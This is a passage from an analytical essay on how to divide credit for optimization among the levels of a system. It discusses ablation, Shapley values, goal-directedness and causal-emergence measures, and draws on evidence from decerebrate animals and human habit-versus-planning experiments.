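A broader objection is that the word "goal" becomes trivial if even a thermostat has one. Some of the view's supporters accept that a thermostat has a goal. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* defines a goal as reducing the error between the actual state and a set point, which is what a thermostat does. But its simulation goes further. The cells start out keeping only their own internal condition stable, and evolution turns them into a collective that arranges itself in the three bands of a French flag, a collective target that no cell had at the start.

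Counting bits makes the objection less serious. If a room's temperature would otherwise be equally likely to fall in any of 16 one-degree bands, a thermostat that keeps it in one band contributes 4 bits, whether or not we say the thermostat wants anything. On the broad definition of optimization, then, many levels can easily be shown to optimize, and the view is interesting only if the lower levels contribute a lot or can cope with disturbances that nothing prepared them for. Kulveit's test also gives a sensible answer for the thermostat, because a description of the switch and heater predicts its behavior so well that attributing beliefs and goals to it adds almost nothing.

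### What the view predicts

If every level optimizes, a part should be able to reach its own target from unfamiliar circumstances, without instructions from above. The scrambled tadpoles are good evidence of this, since evolution is very unlikely to have prepared frogs for having their faces rearranged. One could reply that evolution produced a general rule, such as "keep moving until your neighbours are the right ones". That may well be true, but the cells still have to correct the disturbance when it happens. The two views are compatible in this case, and both conflict with the claim that only planners optimize.

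For neurons, Chklovskii has proposed a more direct test. Experimenters would choose a neuron, perhaps one in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a certain place, and silence its output synapses while leaving its inputs and its ability to fire intact. If the neuron is a controller, it should detect that its firing no longer has any effect and start to change its responses, and the change should reverse when its output returns. If it only responds to its inputs, its responses should not change.

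Finding no change wouldn't refute the theory, because the effect of one neuron may be too small to detect in a large brain. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because silencing the neuron's output alters the activity of other neurons, which in turn alters the neuron's inputs. An ordinary learning rule might then change the neuron's responses even if it isn't controlling anything. The experiment would be more convincing if the theory specified the direction of the change in advance. That requires identifying the state the neuron acts to bring about, which Chklovskii says he can't yet do.

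## How to divide the credit between levels

Even if Chklovskii's experiment succeeded, it would show only that a neuron controls something, not how much of an animal's success depends on that control. The phrase "most of the optimization" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses what to compare the system with. There are at least four ways to measure a level's share. ("Level" here means a rank in a control hierarchy, with a planner above and habits below.)

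- Share of computation is the fraction of the system's computing that the level does.
- Bits of narrowing are how far the level shrinks the set of options that the levels before it left open.
- Loss under ablation is how much worse the outcome gets when someone removes or disables the level.
- Ability to reach new goals is how well the system does, with and without the level, at something it never practised.

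### One traveller and 1,024 plans

Suppose a traveller has 1,024 possible plans for getting to the station, and no two are equally good. Her habits narrow these to the best 16. Her planner has time to check 16 plans, so it checks them all and picks the best. Picking the best of 1,024 plans amounts to 10 bits of optimization.

If credit is divided by share of computation, the planner gets nearly all of it. If recalling the shortlist takes as much computing as checking one plan, the planner does 16/17 of the computing, or 94%. But computing is an input, so a planner that wasted it would get even more credit. Richard Kennaway made a related point in a comment on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*. A score in bits per second would rise with a computer's clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent.

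The habits get more of the credit if we measure it in bits of narrowing. They cut 1,024 plans to 16, which is 6 bits, and the planner cuts 16 to 1, which is 4 bits. These add up to the full 10 bits, but we can't tell from them whether the planner could have managed without the shortlist.

We can find that out by removing one level at a time. The best of $k$ plans drawn at random from $n$ has an average rank of $(n+1)/(k+1)$. Without the planner, the traveller picks one of her 16 habitual plans at random. Its average rank is 17/2 = 8.5, which corresponds to log₂(1,024/8.5) ≈ 6.9 bits, so removing the planner loses 3.1 bits. Without the habits, the planner checks 16 plans drawn at random from all 1,024. The best of them has an average rank of 1,025/17 ≈ 60, which corresponds to 4.1 bits, so removing the habits loses 5.9 bits.

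The two losses add up to 9.0 bits, not 10. The missing bit is the score of a traveller with neither habits nor a planner, since a plan picked at random from all 1,024 has an average rank of 512.5, which is worth 1.0 bit. (These figures convert average ranks into bits. Averaging the bits of each outcome instead gives 1.4 for the random pick, and the losses then fall slightly short of the gain.)

The losses also depend on how many plans the planner has time to check. All the scores below are in bits.

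| Plans the planner can check | Score with both levels | Gain over a random pick | Loss without the planner | Loss without the habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| 64 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 1,024 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

As long as the planner can check no more than 16 plans, the losses add up to the gain. A planner that can check 64 could do part of what the habits do, so the losses add up to only 7.1 bits. A planner that can check all 1,024 would find the best plan by itself, so losing the habits wouldn't reduce the gain, even though they still normally narrow the choice by 6 bits. In that case, 5.9 of the 9.0 bits can't be credited to either level alone, because either could supply them.

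The Shapley value, from game theory, divides such overlaps by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. With 1,024 checks, the habits add 5.9 bits if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their share is 3.0 bits. The planner adds 9.0 bits if it comes first and 3.1 if it comes second, so its share is 6.0. These shares add up to the gain, but neither one predicts the effect of removing a level.

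Now suppose the traveller has to get to an airport instead, and a plan's rank for the station has no bearing on its rank for the airport. Her 16 habitual plans are then no better than 16 random ones. She scores 4.1 bits with the planner and 1.0 without it, so the whole gain comes from the planner. If the planner had time to check all 1,024 plans, she would do best to ignore her habits, and her score would rise from 4.1 to 10 bits. In a real city, routes to different places overlap, so her habits would probably keep some of their value.

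For the same traveller with time to check 16 plans, the planner therefore does 94% of the computing and 40% of the narrowing. It accounts for 34% of the gain if we measure by ablation, and all of the gain when the goal is new.

### A measure of how goal-directed a part is

These calculations assume we know what the traveller wants. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which doesn't always require that knowledge. It puts a number on Dennett's test of whether ascribing a goal helps prediction.

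In their example, there is cheese to the left or right of a mouse, with equal probability, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a decision, which is the direction the mouse takes, and a possible goal, which is getting the cheese.
2. For each rate of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese.
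3. Of these behaviours, choose the one that best predicts what the mouse does. Here, it is going toward the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a coin toss from the accuracy of this prediction.

$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 \text{ nats}$$

This is about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from it scores the same, because that behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. If the goal is unknown, a researcher can try many possible goals and use the one that best predicts the behavior.

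MEG applies to any variable in a causal model, so a researcher could calculate it for the traveller's choice of route, the movements of her legs, and one of her neurons. A part that can't affect the goal scores zero. But the scores aren't shares of a total, because the highest possible score depends on how many decisions a part makes and how many options it has each time. One choice among 1,024 routes can score at most 10 bits, while a neuron that either fires or stays silent on 1,000 occasions could score up to 1,000 bits. A high score is evidence that a level pursues a goal, but not that it contributed more than a level with a lower score.

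MEG also does not reliably distinguish a goal from a step toward it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a distant goal only through some intermediate state, the decision's score for that state is at least as high as its score for the goal. Because MEG depends only on behaviour, a habit and a planner that make the same choices in the same situations get the same score.

The main criticism, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result depends on which variables the observer chooses. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it did. If the observer leaves out what the system really pursues, the score can be much too low. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody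 can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion seems too strong when researchers agree on the variables beforehand, but the dependence on their choice is a serious problem if they make it after seeing the behaviour.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares how well an agent does with how well it could do if it fully used its capabilities. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks may build a poor tower and still be fully goal-directed. The comparison could help researchers tell a failure to pursue the goal from a failure of lower-level skills.

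### Hoel's measure of causation at different scales

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) asks whether a coarse description of a system, such as one in terms of plans, can capture its causes better than a detailed one in terms of neurons.

The calculation starts with a table of how likely each state of the system is to lead to each other state. Treating several states as one gives a coarser table. Hoel scores every table on two properties. Determinism is high when each cause reliably leads to one effect, and specificity is high when different causes lead to different effects. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and together they give

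$$\text{CP} = \text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where CP stands for "causal primitives". A coarse description contributes something if its CP is higher than that of the finer descriptions beneath it.

For example, a system might have eight states, where states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads back to itself. Every state has exactly one effect, so determinism is 1. Specificity is the entropy of the effects, a measure of how varied they are, divided by its maximum. If all eight starting states are equally likely, the entropy is 0.54 bits out of a possible 3, so specificity is 0.18 and CP is also 0.18. If we group states 1 to 7 into a single state A and call state 8 B, then A leads to A and B leads to B. Determinism, specificity and CP are now all 1, so CP is 0.82 higher in the coarse description.

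Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extended the method to every possible way of grouping the states. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, each giving a different description of the system, but usually only a small fraction of the descriptions contribute anything. One example system had a source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states. Only 5 of its 52 descriptions contributed, and the one that grouped the states by these roles contributed most. Some systems are "top-heavy", with most of the gain in the coarsest descriptions, while others are "bottom-heavy". As with the traveller's habits and planner, the contributions generally don't add up to the total.

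The eight-state example comes from *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the gain in an earlier version of the theory was only a matter of normalization. That version compared 0.54 bits of information in the detailed description with 1 bit in the coarse one, but it got the 1 bit by making A and B equally likely. If all eight detailed states are equally likely, A is seven times as likely as B, and the coarse description also carries 0.54 bits. It can't carry more than the detailed description, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out the coarse one.

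Hoel replies that the new version shows a gain even without equal probabilities. It does here, since the coarse description still has a CP of 0.54 when A is seven times as likely as B. But both descriptions carry the same 0.54 bits, and the coarse one scores higher only because the formula divides its 0.54 bits by 1 bit instead of 3. So Aaronson's objection still has some merit.

A better reply directly uses the probabilities from which Hoel builds his measure. No single state from 1 to 7 is necessary for the effect, because any of the other six would also have produced it, but A is necessary. So the coarse description identifies the cause more precisely, even though it predicts nothing new.

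Another objection to the earlier version, raised in *Causal Emergence* (2022), is that it can group states with different effects. Changing the group as a whole is then ambiguous, much as "raising total cholesterol" is ambiguous if one kind of cholesterol is harmful and another protective. Jansma and Hoel say that earlier mathematical criticisms don't apply to the new version, but they allow descriptions that don't preserve the system's detailed behaviour, so the ambiguity probably remains.

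A more basic limitation for questions about optimization is that the theory doesn't rank outcomes. A machine that reliably causes disasters can score as high as one that prevents them. The theory also gives coarse descriptions no credit when every detailed state leads to a unique next state. A chess program could run on such a computer, and its search would get no credit even though it selected every move.

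Jansma and Hoel tested only small systems, the largest with 40 states. In *Now published*, an essay about the theory, Hoel suggests that a person has free will only if their psychological states dominate their other levels. He thinks experiments might test this but doesn't report any.

### What removing a part can't show

Researchers can actually carry out ablation, but the results are easy to misread, for example when damage spreads to other parts. Suppose that removing the traveller's planner also disrupts her habits, so that they keep the best 64 plans instead of the best 16. A random pick from these has an average rank of 32.5, so the loss grows from 3.1 bits to 5.0. An experimenter who attributed the whole loss to the missing planner would overstate its contribution by 1.9 bits.

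Other parts can also compensate for a removed part, so the measured loss understates its contribution. Jansma and Hoel note that systems with causal emergence may be more resistant to the removal of their smallest parts. When the traveller's planner can check all 1,024 plans, removing her habits makes them seem to do nothing. Removing both levels lowers the score by 9.0 bits, far more than the 3.1 bits lost by removing the planner alone, which shows that the two levels overlap.

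The size of the loss also depends on what replaces the planner. The traveller might follow her strongest habit instead of picking one at random. If that habit is the third-best plan, the loss is only 1.6 bits.

Finally, a part can be necessary without optimizing anything. A chess computer can't play without its power supply, but the power supply doesn't choose any of the moves. Ablation tests only necessity, which Hoel distinguishes from sufficiency. A cause is necessary if the effect wouldn't happen without it, and sufficient if it reliably brings about the effect.

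MEG can lead to the same mistake. If a researcher lists "on" and "off" as the power supply's options, staying on is always the best choice for winning, so the power supply gets the maximum score. A better test is to change the goal. If someone tells the computer to lose, its search will pick different moves, while the power supply will do what it did before.

Philosophers have proposed experiments that change a part to see how the whole responds and change the whole to see how the part responds. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (Şerban, 2026) argues that one leading account of such experiments reduces to causal mediation, in which a part passes on the effect of one thing to another. For optimization, this suggests testing whether changing the goal affects the part, and then whether changing the part affects the outcome. The power supply would pass only the second test.

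### What each view predicts

The four views predict different results for most of these tests. The table omits share of computation because none of the views depends on it.

| Test | Simple parts that optimize nothing | Planning | Earlier learning or evolution | Every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the narrowing | It comes from how the parts are connected | Most happens when the planner chooses | Most happened before the system acted | Each level does a substantial part |
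| Remove the planner but keep the task familiar | Little loss | Large loss | Little loss | Some loss, but lower levels still reach their own targets |
| Remove learned habits but keep the planner | Large loss if this changes the connections | Small loss if the planner has time to search | Large loss | Some loss, which other levels partly correct |
| Set a new goal with no time to relearn | Failure until the parts or connections change | Success with the planner and failure without it | Failure unless the goal resembles earlier ones | Partial success, with lower levels adjusting by themselves |
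| Disturb a lower part and cut off its instructions | It keeps following its rule, whatever the result | It can't correct anything the planner would have handled | It corrects only the kinds of disturbance it was prepared for | It returns to its own target |
| Look for look-ahead inside the system and alter it | There is none to alter | The choice changes | There is little, and altering it rarely matters | The choice changes, but lower levels keep their targets |

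If simple parts are enough for a familiar task, removing the planner should hurt performance little. The same is true if earlier learning did most of the optimizing. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would also have to compare the trained system with an untrained one of the same design. If learning did most of the optimizing, the untrained system should do badly even though its parts follow the same rules.

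## Evidence from brains

Since at least the 1850s, physiologists have tested what a nervous system can do without its upper levels by cutting the brain or spinal cord and observing what the part below the cut still does. Levels here are ranks in a control hierarchy, with the spinal cord near the bottom and the cortex near the top. As in all ablation experiments, damage spreads and the remaining parts compensate, which weakens the evidence. But several of these experiments come close to the test of disturbing a lower part after cutting off its instructions from above.

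### Cats that walk without a forebrain

Decerebration is a cut through the midbrain that disconnects the cortex and the rest of the forebrain from the brainstem and spinal cord. *Activation of Brainstem Neurons During Mesencephalic Locomotor Region-Evoked Locomotion in the Cat* reports on ten cats that had this operation. When the experimenters electrically stimulated a small region of the midbrain, some cats walked on a treadmill. Others hung with their legs dangling while electrodes on their leg nerves recorded the rhythm of walking, which one cat kept up for a total of 157 minutes. Experiments on cats first identified this midbrain region in the 1960s, and *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (Noga and Whelan, 2022) lists similar regions in lampreys, skates, pigs, monkeys and humans.

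The cats did not start walking on their own, so the experimenters used an electrode to make them walk. A sling held up their hindquarters. The experiment therefore shows that the lower levels can produce steps, but not that they can keep a cat upright or guide it to a destination.

A lower cut leaves even less of the nervous system connected to the hind legs. In *State- and Condition-Dependent Modulation of the Hindlimb Locomotor Pattern*, the experimenters cut completely through cats' spinal cords near the bottom of the chest, so the brain could no longer send signals to the hind legs. They then studied how the hind legs walked at different speeds. Some of the cats had practised on a treadmill for 20 minutes a day, five days a week, for five weeks. The cats also lost control of their bladders after the operation.

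Drugs can silence a brain region without cutting tissue. In *The regulation of rhythmic locomotion by motor cortical and dopaminergic inputs* (2025), an injection reduced activity in the mouse striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, by about 96%. Mice with both the striatum and motor cortex silenced could still run forward on a treadmill with their front legs.

All of this is ordinary walking, which had ample opportunity to evolve. Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues (2021) tested a stranger gait in *Simultaneous bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats*. They put decerebrate cats on a treadmill with two belts running in opposite directions and stimulated the spinal cord. One hind leg walked forward while the other walked backward.

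No cat's ancestors needed to walk this way, so the result is better evidence that the lower levels can deal with something new. But each leg moved much as it does in normal forward or backward walking, so the spinal cord may simply have run two ready-made patterns at once, each triggered by sensory signals from that leg.

### A frog's foot and an octopus's arm

In 1858, George Paton, a doctor in Canada West, cut a frog's spinal cord just behind the skull and removed the whole brain. His paper *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* reports that the frog stopped breathing. He let it rest, then touched the right side of its lower back with a needle point. The frog raised its right hind foot and passed its toes over the spot. When he touched the left side, the left hind foot did the same. When he touched the right shoulder, the right hind foot reached that too.

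Frogs keep more of their behaviour when more of the brain is left intact. *On the Perceptive Power of the Spinal Chord*, another early report, describes a frog that had lost only its cerebral lobes, the front part of the brain. It breathed normally and sat in shallow water for weeks, hardly moving unless something irritated it. It turned over when laid on its back, leapt away when its foot was released, and used its hind feet to push away whatever was touching it.

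These reflexes require the spinal cord. Destroying the cord stops them at once, according to *Anatomy and Physiology*, a report in an early medical journal. If the animal is cut into several pieces, each piece that contains some of the cord still has reflexes.

The wiping reflex is optimization on the broad definition, because irritation at any of many places on the body leads to a movement that would remove it. Nothing suggests that the reflex involves planning. *On Reflex Motions* describes headless frogs that scratched, jumped or pulled away depending on what the experimenter did, and remarks that the animal seemed to have chosen the most suitable of several means. But a policy with a different response for each kind of touch would look the same.

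How much the frog loses depends on how we rank the outcomes. If the best outcome is a foot on the irritated spot, Paton's frog loses very little when its brain is removed. If the best outcome is being alive in a pond a month later, a frog probably loses nearly everything even when only its cerebral lobes are removed, since an animal that seldom moves unless touched won't catch much food.

Much of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. To reach for something, an octopus sends a bend travelling along an arm toward the target. According to *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, the brain has to control only three or four quantities for this, including two for the direction of the arm's base and one for the travelling bend. The same article cites an experiment in which Sumbre and colleagues (2001) applied short bursts of electrical pulses to the nerve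 cords of severed arms, and the arms extended in the typical way.

Severed octopus arms can probe, grip with their suckers and recoil from something unpleasant, according to *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus*. In a whole animal, the decision about which behaviour to carry out seems to come from the brain, so a severed arm lacks it. The brain's commands may be fairly general. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* explains that experimenters who stimulated the highest motor centres made several arms move identically, but couldn't move one particular arm by itself. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* (2025) reported that nerve activity recorded in a detached arm during the first tenth of a second after a touch predicted how the arm would move.

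Removing one part of a brain can mislead researchers about what that part does, as a set of octopus experiments shows. A severed arm will accept a sardine but reject one soaked in bitter quinine, according to *Designing Brains for Pain*. Yet an octopus that had lost the upper part of its brain and kept the lower part could no longer reject objects, unless the experimenters had spared one system within the upper part. The lower brain apparently holds back the arm's reflex, and the spared system releases it. Someone who had only removed the upper brain would have wrongly concluded that it did the rejecting.

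### Rats, cats and people without a working cortex

Most researchers would look for a mammal's planner in the cortex, so mammals without a cortex are a harder test for the planning view. *Affect before diagnosis* (2026) recounts a classroom exercise by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, in which sixteen graduate students watched pairs of rats for half an hour. One rat in each pair had lost its cortex at three days old, and the other had had a sham operation. Asked which rat had no cortex, twelve of the sixteen students chose the wrong one, typically because the rat without a cortex seemed more engaged.

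If all sixteen had guessed independently, there would have been about a 4% chance of at least twelve being wrong. The exercise is modest evidence that the operation made the rats livelier, and better evidence that watching them for half an hour doesn't reveal what they had lost. The rats were also very young when they had the operation, so the rest of the brain had until adulthood to compensate.

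Longer studies do reveal losses. Rats with almost no cortex still eat, groom, swim, find their way around and fight, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025). It also concludes that rats need the cortex to learn about places and contexts, while lower structures are enough to learn simple links between a cue and a response. This fits an older experiment by Oakley, described in *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*, in which rats that had lost 98.8% of the neocortex took no more trials than normal rats to complete their preliminary training in an apparatus with two doors and a food reward.

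Cats without a cortex keep much of their emotional behaviour. In the early twentieth century, Robert Woodworth and Charles Sherrington found that such cats bared their teeth, growled and hissed, as *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* recounts. *Affect before diagnosis* adds that they fly into extreme rages at things that would barely bother a normal cat. They can still attack, but they have lost much of their ability to hold back when an attack isn't warranted. Children born without a cerebral cortex still smile, laugh and fuss in suitable situations, according to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*.

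These animals are hard to reconcile with the claim that only planners optimize. They fit much better with Byrnes's account of the brain, in which the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the innate drives and part of the learning machinery lies below the cortex. Most of the abilities that survive are ones any rat or cat needs, so evolution could have prepared them. The animals mostly lose the ability to tell when and where to use them.

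Balaguer and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that people with damage to the front of the cortex often carry out multi-step tasks, such as making coffee, in a disordered sequence that doesn't reach the goal. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, have trouble imagining the future situations a plan involves.

### How psychologists tell plans from habits

Experimenters can't remove a healthy person's planner, so they look for signs of planning in people's choices. In the traditional test, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and a second lever for another. The experimenter then makes the animal dislike one flavour, for example by pairing it with illness in a different setting, and lets it press the levers again without giving it any food. An animal that predicts what each lever will bring should avoid the one for the flavour it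 now dislikes, whereas an animal acting from habit should press both as before, because pressing a lever has never had a bad result.

According to *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), newly trained animals behave like planners, but after a great deal of practice they can become insensitive to changes in the outcomes of their actions. The two kinds of behaviour also depend on different brain regions. So an animal can begin by planning an action and later produce the same action out of habit.

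*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a test for people that yields many more choices, now known as the two-step task. On each trial, a person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a red screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two further options, each paying money with its own probability, which drifts slowly during the experiment.

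The informative trials are the ones on which the first choice leads to the unusual screen. Suppose that a player thinks red and blue are each worth 0.5. She chooses A, lands on blue, and wins. She now thinks blue is worth 0.6. If she plans, she works out what each first choice is worth:

$$A: \; 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$$

$$B: \; 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

So she should switch to B, which usually leads to blue, even though she just won after choosing A. If she acts from habit, the win makes her more likely to choose A again. The two strategies lead to different choices only after an unusual screen.

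| What happened on the last trial | Habit makes her more likely to | Planning makes her more likely to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | Repeat her first choice | Repeat her first choice |
| Usual screen, didn't win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, won | Repeat her first choice | Switch |
| Unusual screen, didn't win | Switch | Repeat her first choice |

Seventeen people each played 201 trials, and as a group they showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as expected from planning. The habit pattern was clear in 14 people and the planning pattern in 10. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that mixed planning and habit, and for the median person the weights were 39% and 61%, respectively.

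The ventral striatum responds when a reward is better or worse than expected. Most researchers had thought that the expectations behind this response came from habit learning alone. Using brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that they also reflected planning, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. The habit and planning systems may therefore not be separate parts that an experimenter could remove one at a time.

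The 39% figure describes how to predict people's choices, not how much of the optimization the planner does. Akam and colleagues simulated players to measure how much planning helps in this task. A player who chose at random won on half of the trials. The best habit-based player won on 55.8% and the best planner on 55.7%, a difference within the random variation between simulations. If we rank outcomes by money won, planning in the original two-step task adds nothing to what habit can achieve alone.

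Akam and colleagues also simulated a simpler version in which planning helps. The usual screen appeared 80% of the time, players made no second choice, and the chances of winning on the two screens alternated between 80% and 20%. The planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habit-based player on 59.4%. Real people may respond to such differences in how much planning helps. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) studied whether people learn when planning is worth the effort, and concluded that the demands of the environment guide how people divide control between planning and habit.

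### Habits that imitate planning

In the two-step task, a clever habit can also look like planning. Akam and colleagues describe a player who learns rules such as "if I just won on blue, choose B". Because B usually leads to blue, this rule gives the same choice as planning, even after a win on the screen her last choice rarely leads to. But she is following a policy that takes account of where she last won, without predicting anything when she chooses.

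A second imitator tracks which screen is currently better and has a fixed response to each, choosing B when blue is better and A when red is better. It also behaves much like a planner. In the simpler version of the task, both imitators win more often than a player with simple habits, so an animal or person with enough practice has a reason to learn these strategies.

Even a simple habit can produce the planning pattern if researchers change the design of the task. In the simpler version, a player who has already learned to prefer the better option tends to get the usual screen followed by a win, and tends to choose that option again because she already preferred it. An analysis that compares only successive trials wrongly attributes the repetition to the screen and the win. Akam and colleagues confirmed that researchers can correct for this by also accounting for whether each choice was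 the better one. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise showed that fairly small changes to the task can make pure habit look like planning.

A better test changes where the options lead. If A starts leading to blue most of the time, someone who follows the rule "if I just won on blue, choose B" will get the wrong screen until she learns a new rule. A planner only has to update her model of where A and B lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used a version of the task with such reversals to rule out these imitations of planning.

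A person's choice also doesn't show when she used her knowledge of where the options lead. After winning on blue, she might immediately conclude that B is a good option and remember this when the next trial starts. Her choice would look exactly as if she had planned it then, although she did most of the reasoning before the trial began.

### When people understand the task

The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who plans with a wrong model can appear to act from habit. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue, and wrongly concludes that the two options have swapped destinations. If she wins, she will choose A again to get back to blue. An experimenter would count this as habit, even though the player chose A by predicting, wrongly, where it would lead.

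Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came across this problem by accident. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes how they got results that neither habit nor planning could explain, and concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task. They rewrote the instructions as a story with causes and effects. In one version, participants travelled by magic carpet, and the story explained why they sometimes arrived at the wrong place. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), they reported that people given these instructions mostly planned and showed little or no sign of simple habit.

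In 2022, Luna and Luque repeated the magic-carpet experiment with 59 people, compared with 24 in the original. These participants also had the improved instructions, but they mixed planning and habit, and planned significantly less than those in the original. Excluding everyone who had misunderstood any part of the task made no meaningful difference. In a second group of 59, each option always stayed in the same place on the screen, so choosing it always took the same movement. This group showed somewhat stronger signs of habit in one analysis but not in another.

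The instructions clearly matter, but the replication is a good reason to doubt that people only plan once they understand the task. It is also unclear how well the task measures habit. Habits should get stronger with practice, but Economides and colleagues found in 2015 that people planned more after extended training. Luna and Luque acknowledge this finding and suggest that those participants may have started with a wrong model and gradually corrected it. That is plausible, but then a person's apparent mixture of habit and planning could have at least three sources: actual habits, a poor model, or a clever rule that imitates planning.

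### How far ahead people look, and in what units

The two-step task gives people only one step to look ahead, while board games allow many more. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) fitted a model of search to people's moves in a four-in-a-row game and found that more expert players planned further ahead. Practice therefore increased planning in this game, although it can reduce it in an animal pressing a lever. A habit is enough for the animal because the lever stays the same, but a board game keeps producing new positions. However, the depth of planning is estimated from a model. If experts also judge positions better in some way that the model leaves out, some of what looks like deeper search could be better judgement.

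Balaguer and colleagues used a subway experiment to study what a plan consists of. They recruited 22 people, including the paper's first author, and excluded two who made too many mistakes. The participants spent 45 minutes learning the map, and two days later made journeys from memory in a brain scanner, choosing a direction at each station. They averaged about 89 journeys of 5.5 steps each, and in 78% of them every move brought them closer to the destination.

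If people plan station by station, they should respond more slowly when many stations remain, but if they plan line by line, the number of remaining line changes should matter more. Balaguer and colleagues included both numbers in a single analysis, along with two other measures of distance. Dividing each of their t statistics by the square root of the number of participants (20) gives a standardized effect size.

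| What remained of the journey | t | Effect size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line changes | 3.46 | 0.77 | 0.003 |
| Stations | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.223 |
| Doubling back | 4.26 | 0.95 | < 0.001 |
| Interchange stations, whether or not the person changed lines | −0.49 | −0.11 | 0.628 |

The effect of line changes is large. The result for stations is weak, but stations may still have had an effect, because an experiment with 20 people would usually miss an effect of 0.28. Activity in the premotor cortex also increased with the number of remaining stations. People were slower when a route required them to double back, so they apparently kept the geometry of the map in mind as well as a list of lines.

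Balaguer and colleagues say they measured the burden of holding a plan in mind, not the search that produced it. They looked for signs of route-finding in the scans from when the start and destination appeared, but found nothing convincing. So the experiment is good evidence that people have hierarchical plans, but weaker evidence about how they arrive at them.

The plans in this experiment were also small. With at most four directions at each step, a journey of 5.5 steps has at most 4^5.5, or 2,048, possible sequences of moves. Picking one of them takes 11 bits of narrowing, close to the 10 bits needed to pick one plan out of 1,024.

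### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, whatever the task. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspect it to identify which of about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements it is in, which takes 65 bits of information. One record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second.

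Zheng and Meister calculate that one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion, more than 100 million times the rate of human behaviour. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, which is about the rate of a whole person's behaviour. They find no convincing explanation for the gap between sensory input and behaviour.

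These bits measure how many different actions a person could have produced, without ranking the results. A typist who copies a terrible novel produces about as many bits as one who copies a good one. The low rate therefore doesn't show that planning is too slow to account for much of what people achieve.

A single bit can also matter more than hundreds of others. When the traveller's usual line closes, choosing the other subway route over the bus takes 1 bit, or a tenth of a second's worth of behaviour, and raises her chance of catching the train from 0.5 to 0.9. The message she writes to a friend while waiting on the platform may take hundreds of bits without affecting her arrival.

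The limit is also far too high to matter for most plans. A rate of 10 bits a second adds up to 24,000 bits in forty minutes, while picking the best of 1,024 plans takes 10 bits. In a city with 1,000 street corners, naming the two subgoals that greatly shorten a twelve-step search takes about 20 bits, or two seconds.

The estimate has little bearing on the lower levels, because Zheng and Meister leave out most of what those levels do. They treat small differences in the force or timing of a keystroke as noise, since these don't affect which letter appears. That is reasonable for typing, but when someone walks on ice, such differences determine whether she falls. A count of her deliberate choices would leave out nearly all the corrections that keep her upright.

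Zheng and Meister also use the rate to compare how much information people get from learning and from evolution. Someone who took in information at the maximum rate, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 30 billion bits. The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion. Both figures are generous upper limits on storage, so they don't show whether learning or evolution did more of the optimizing. A few inherited bits that make injuries painful may do more for a person's survival than a billion bits of memorized playing cards.

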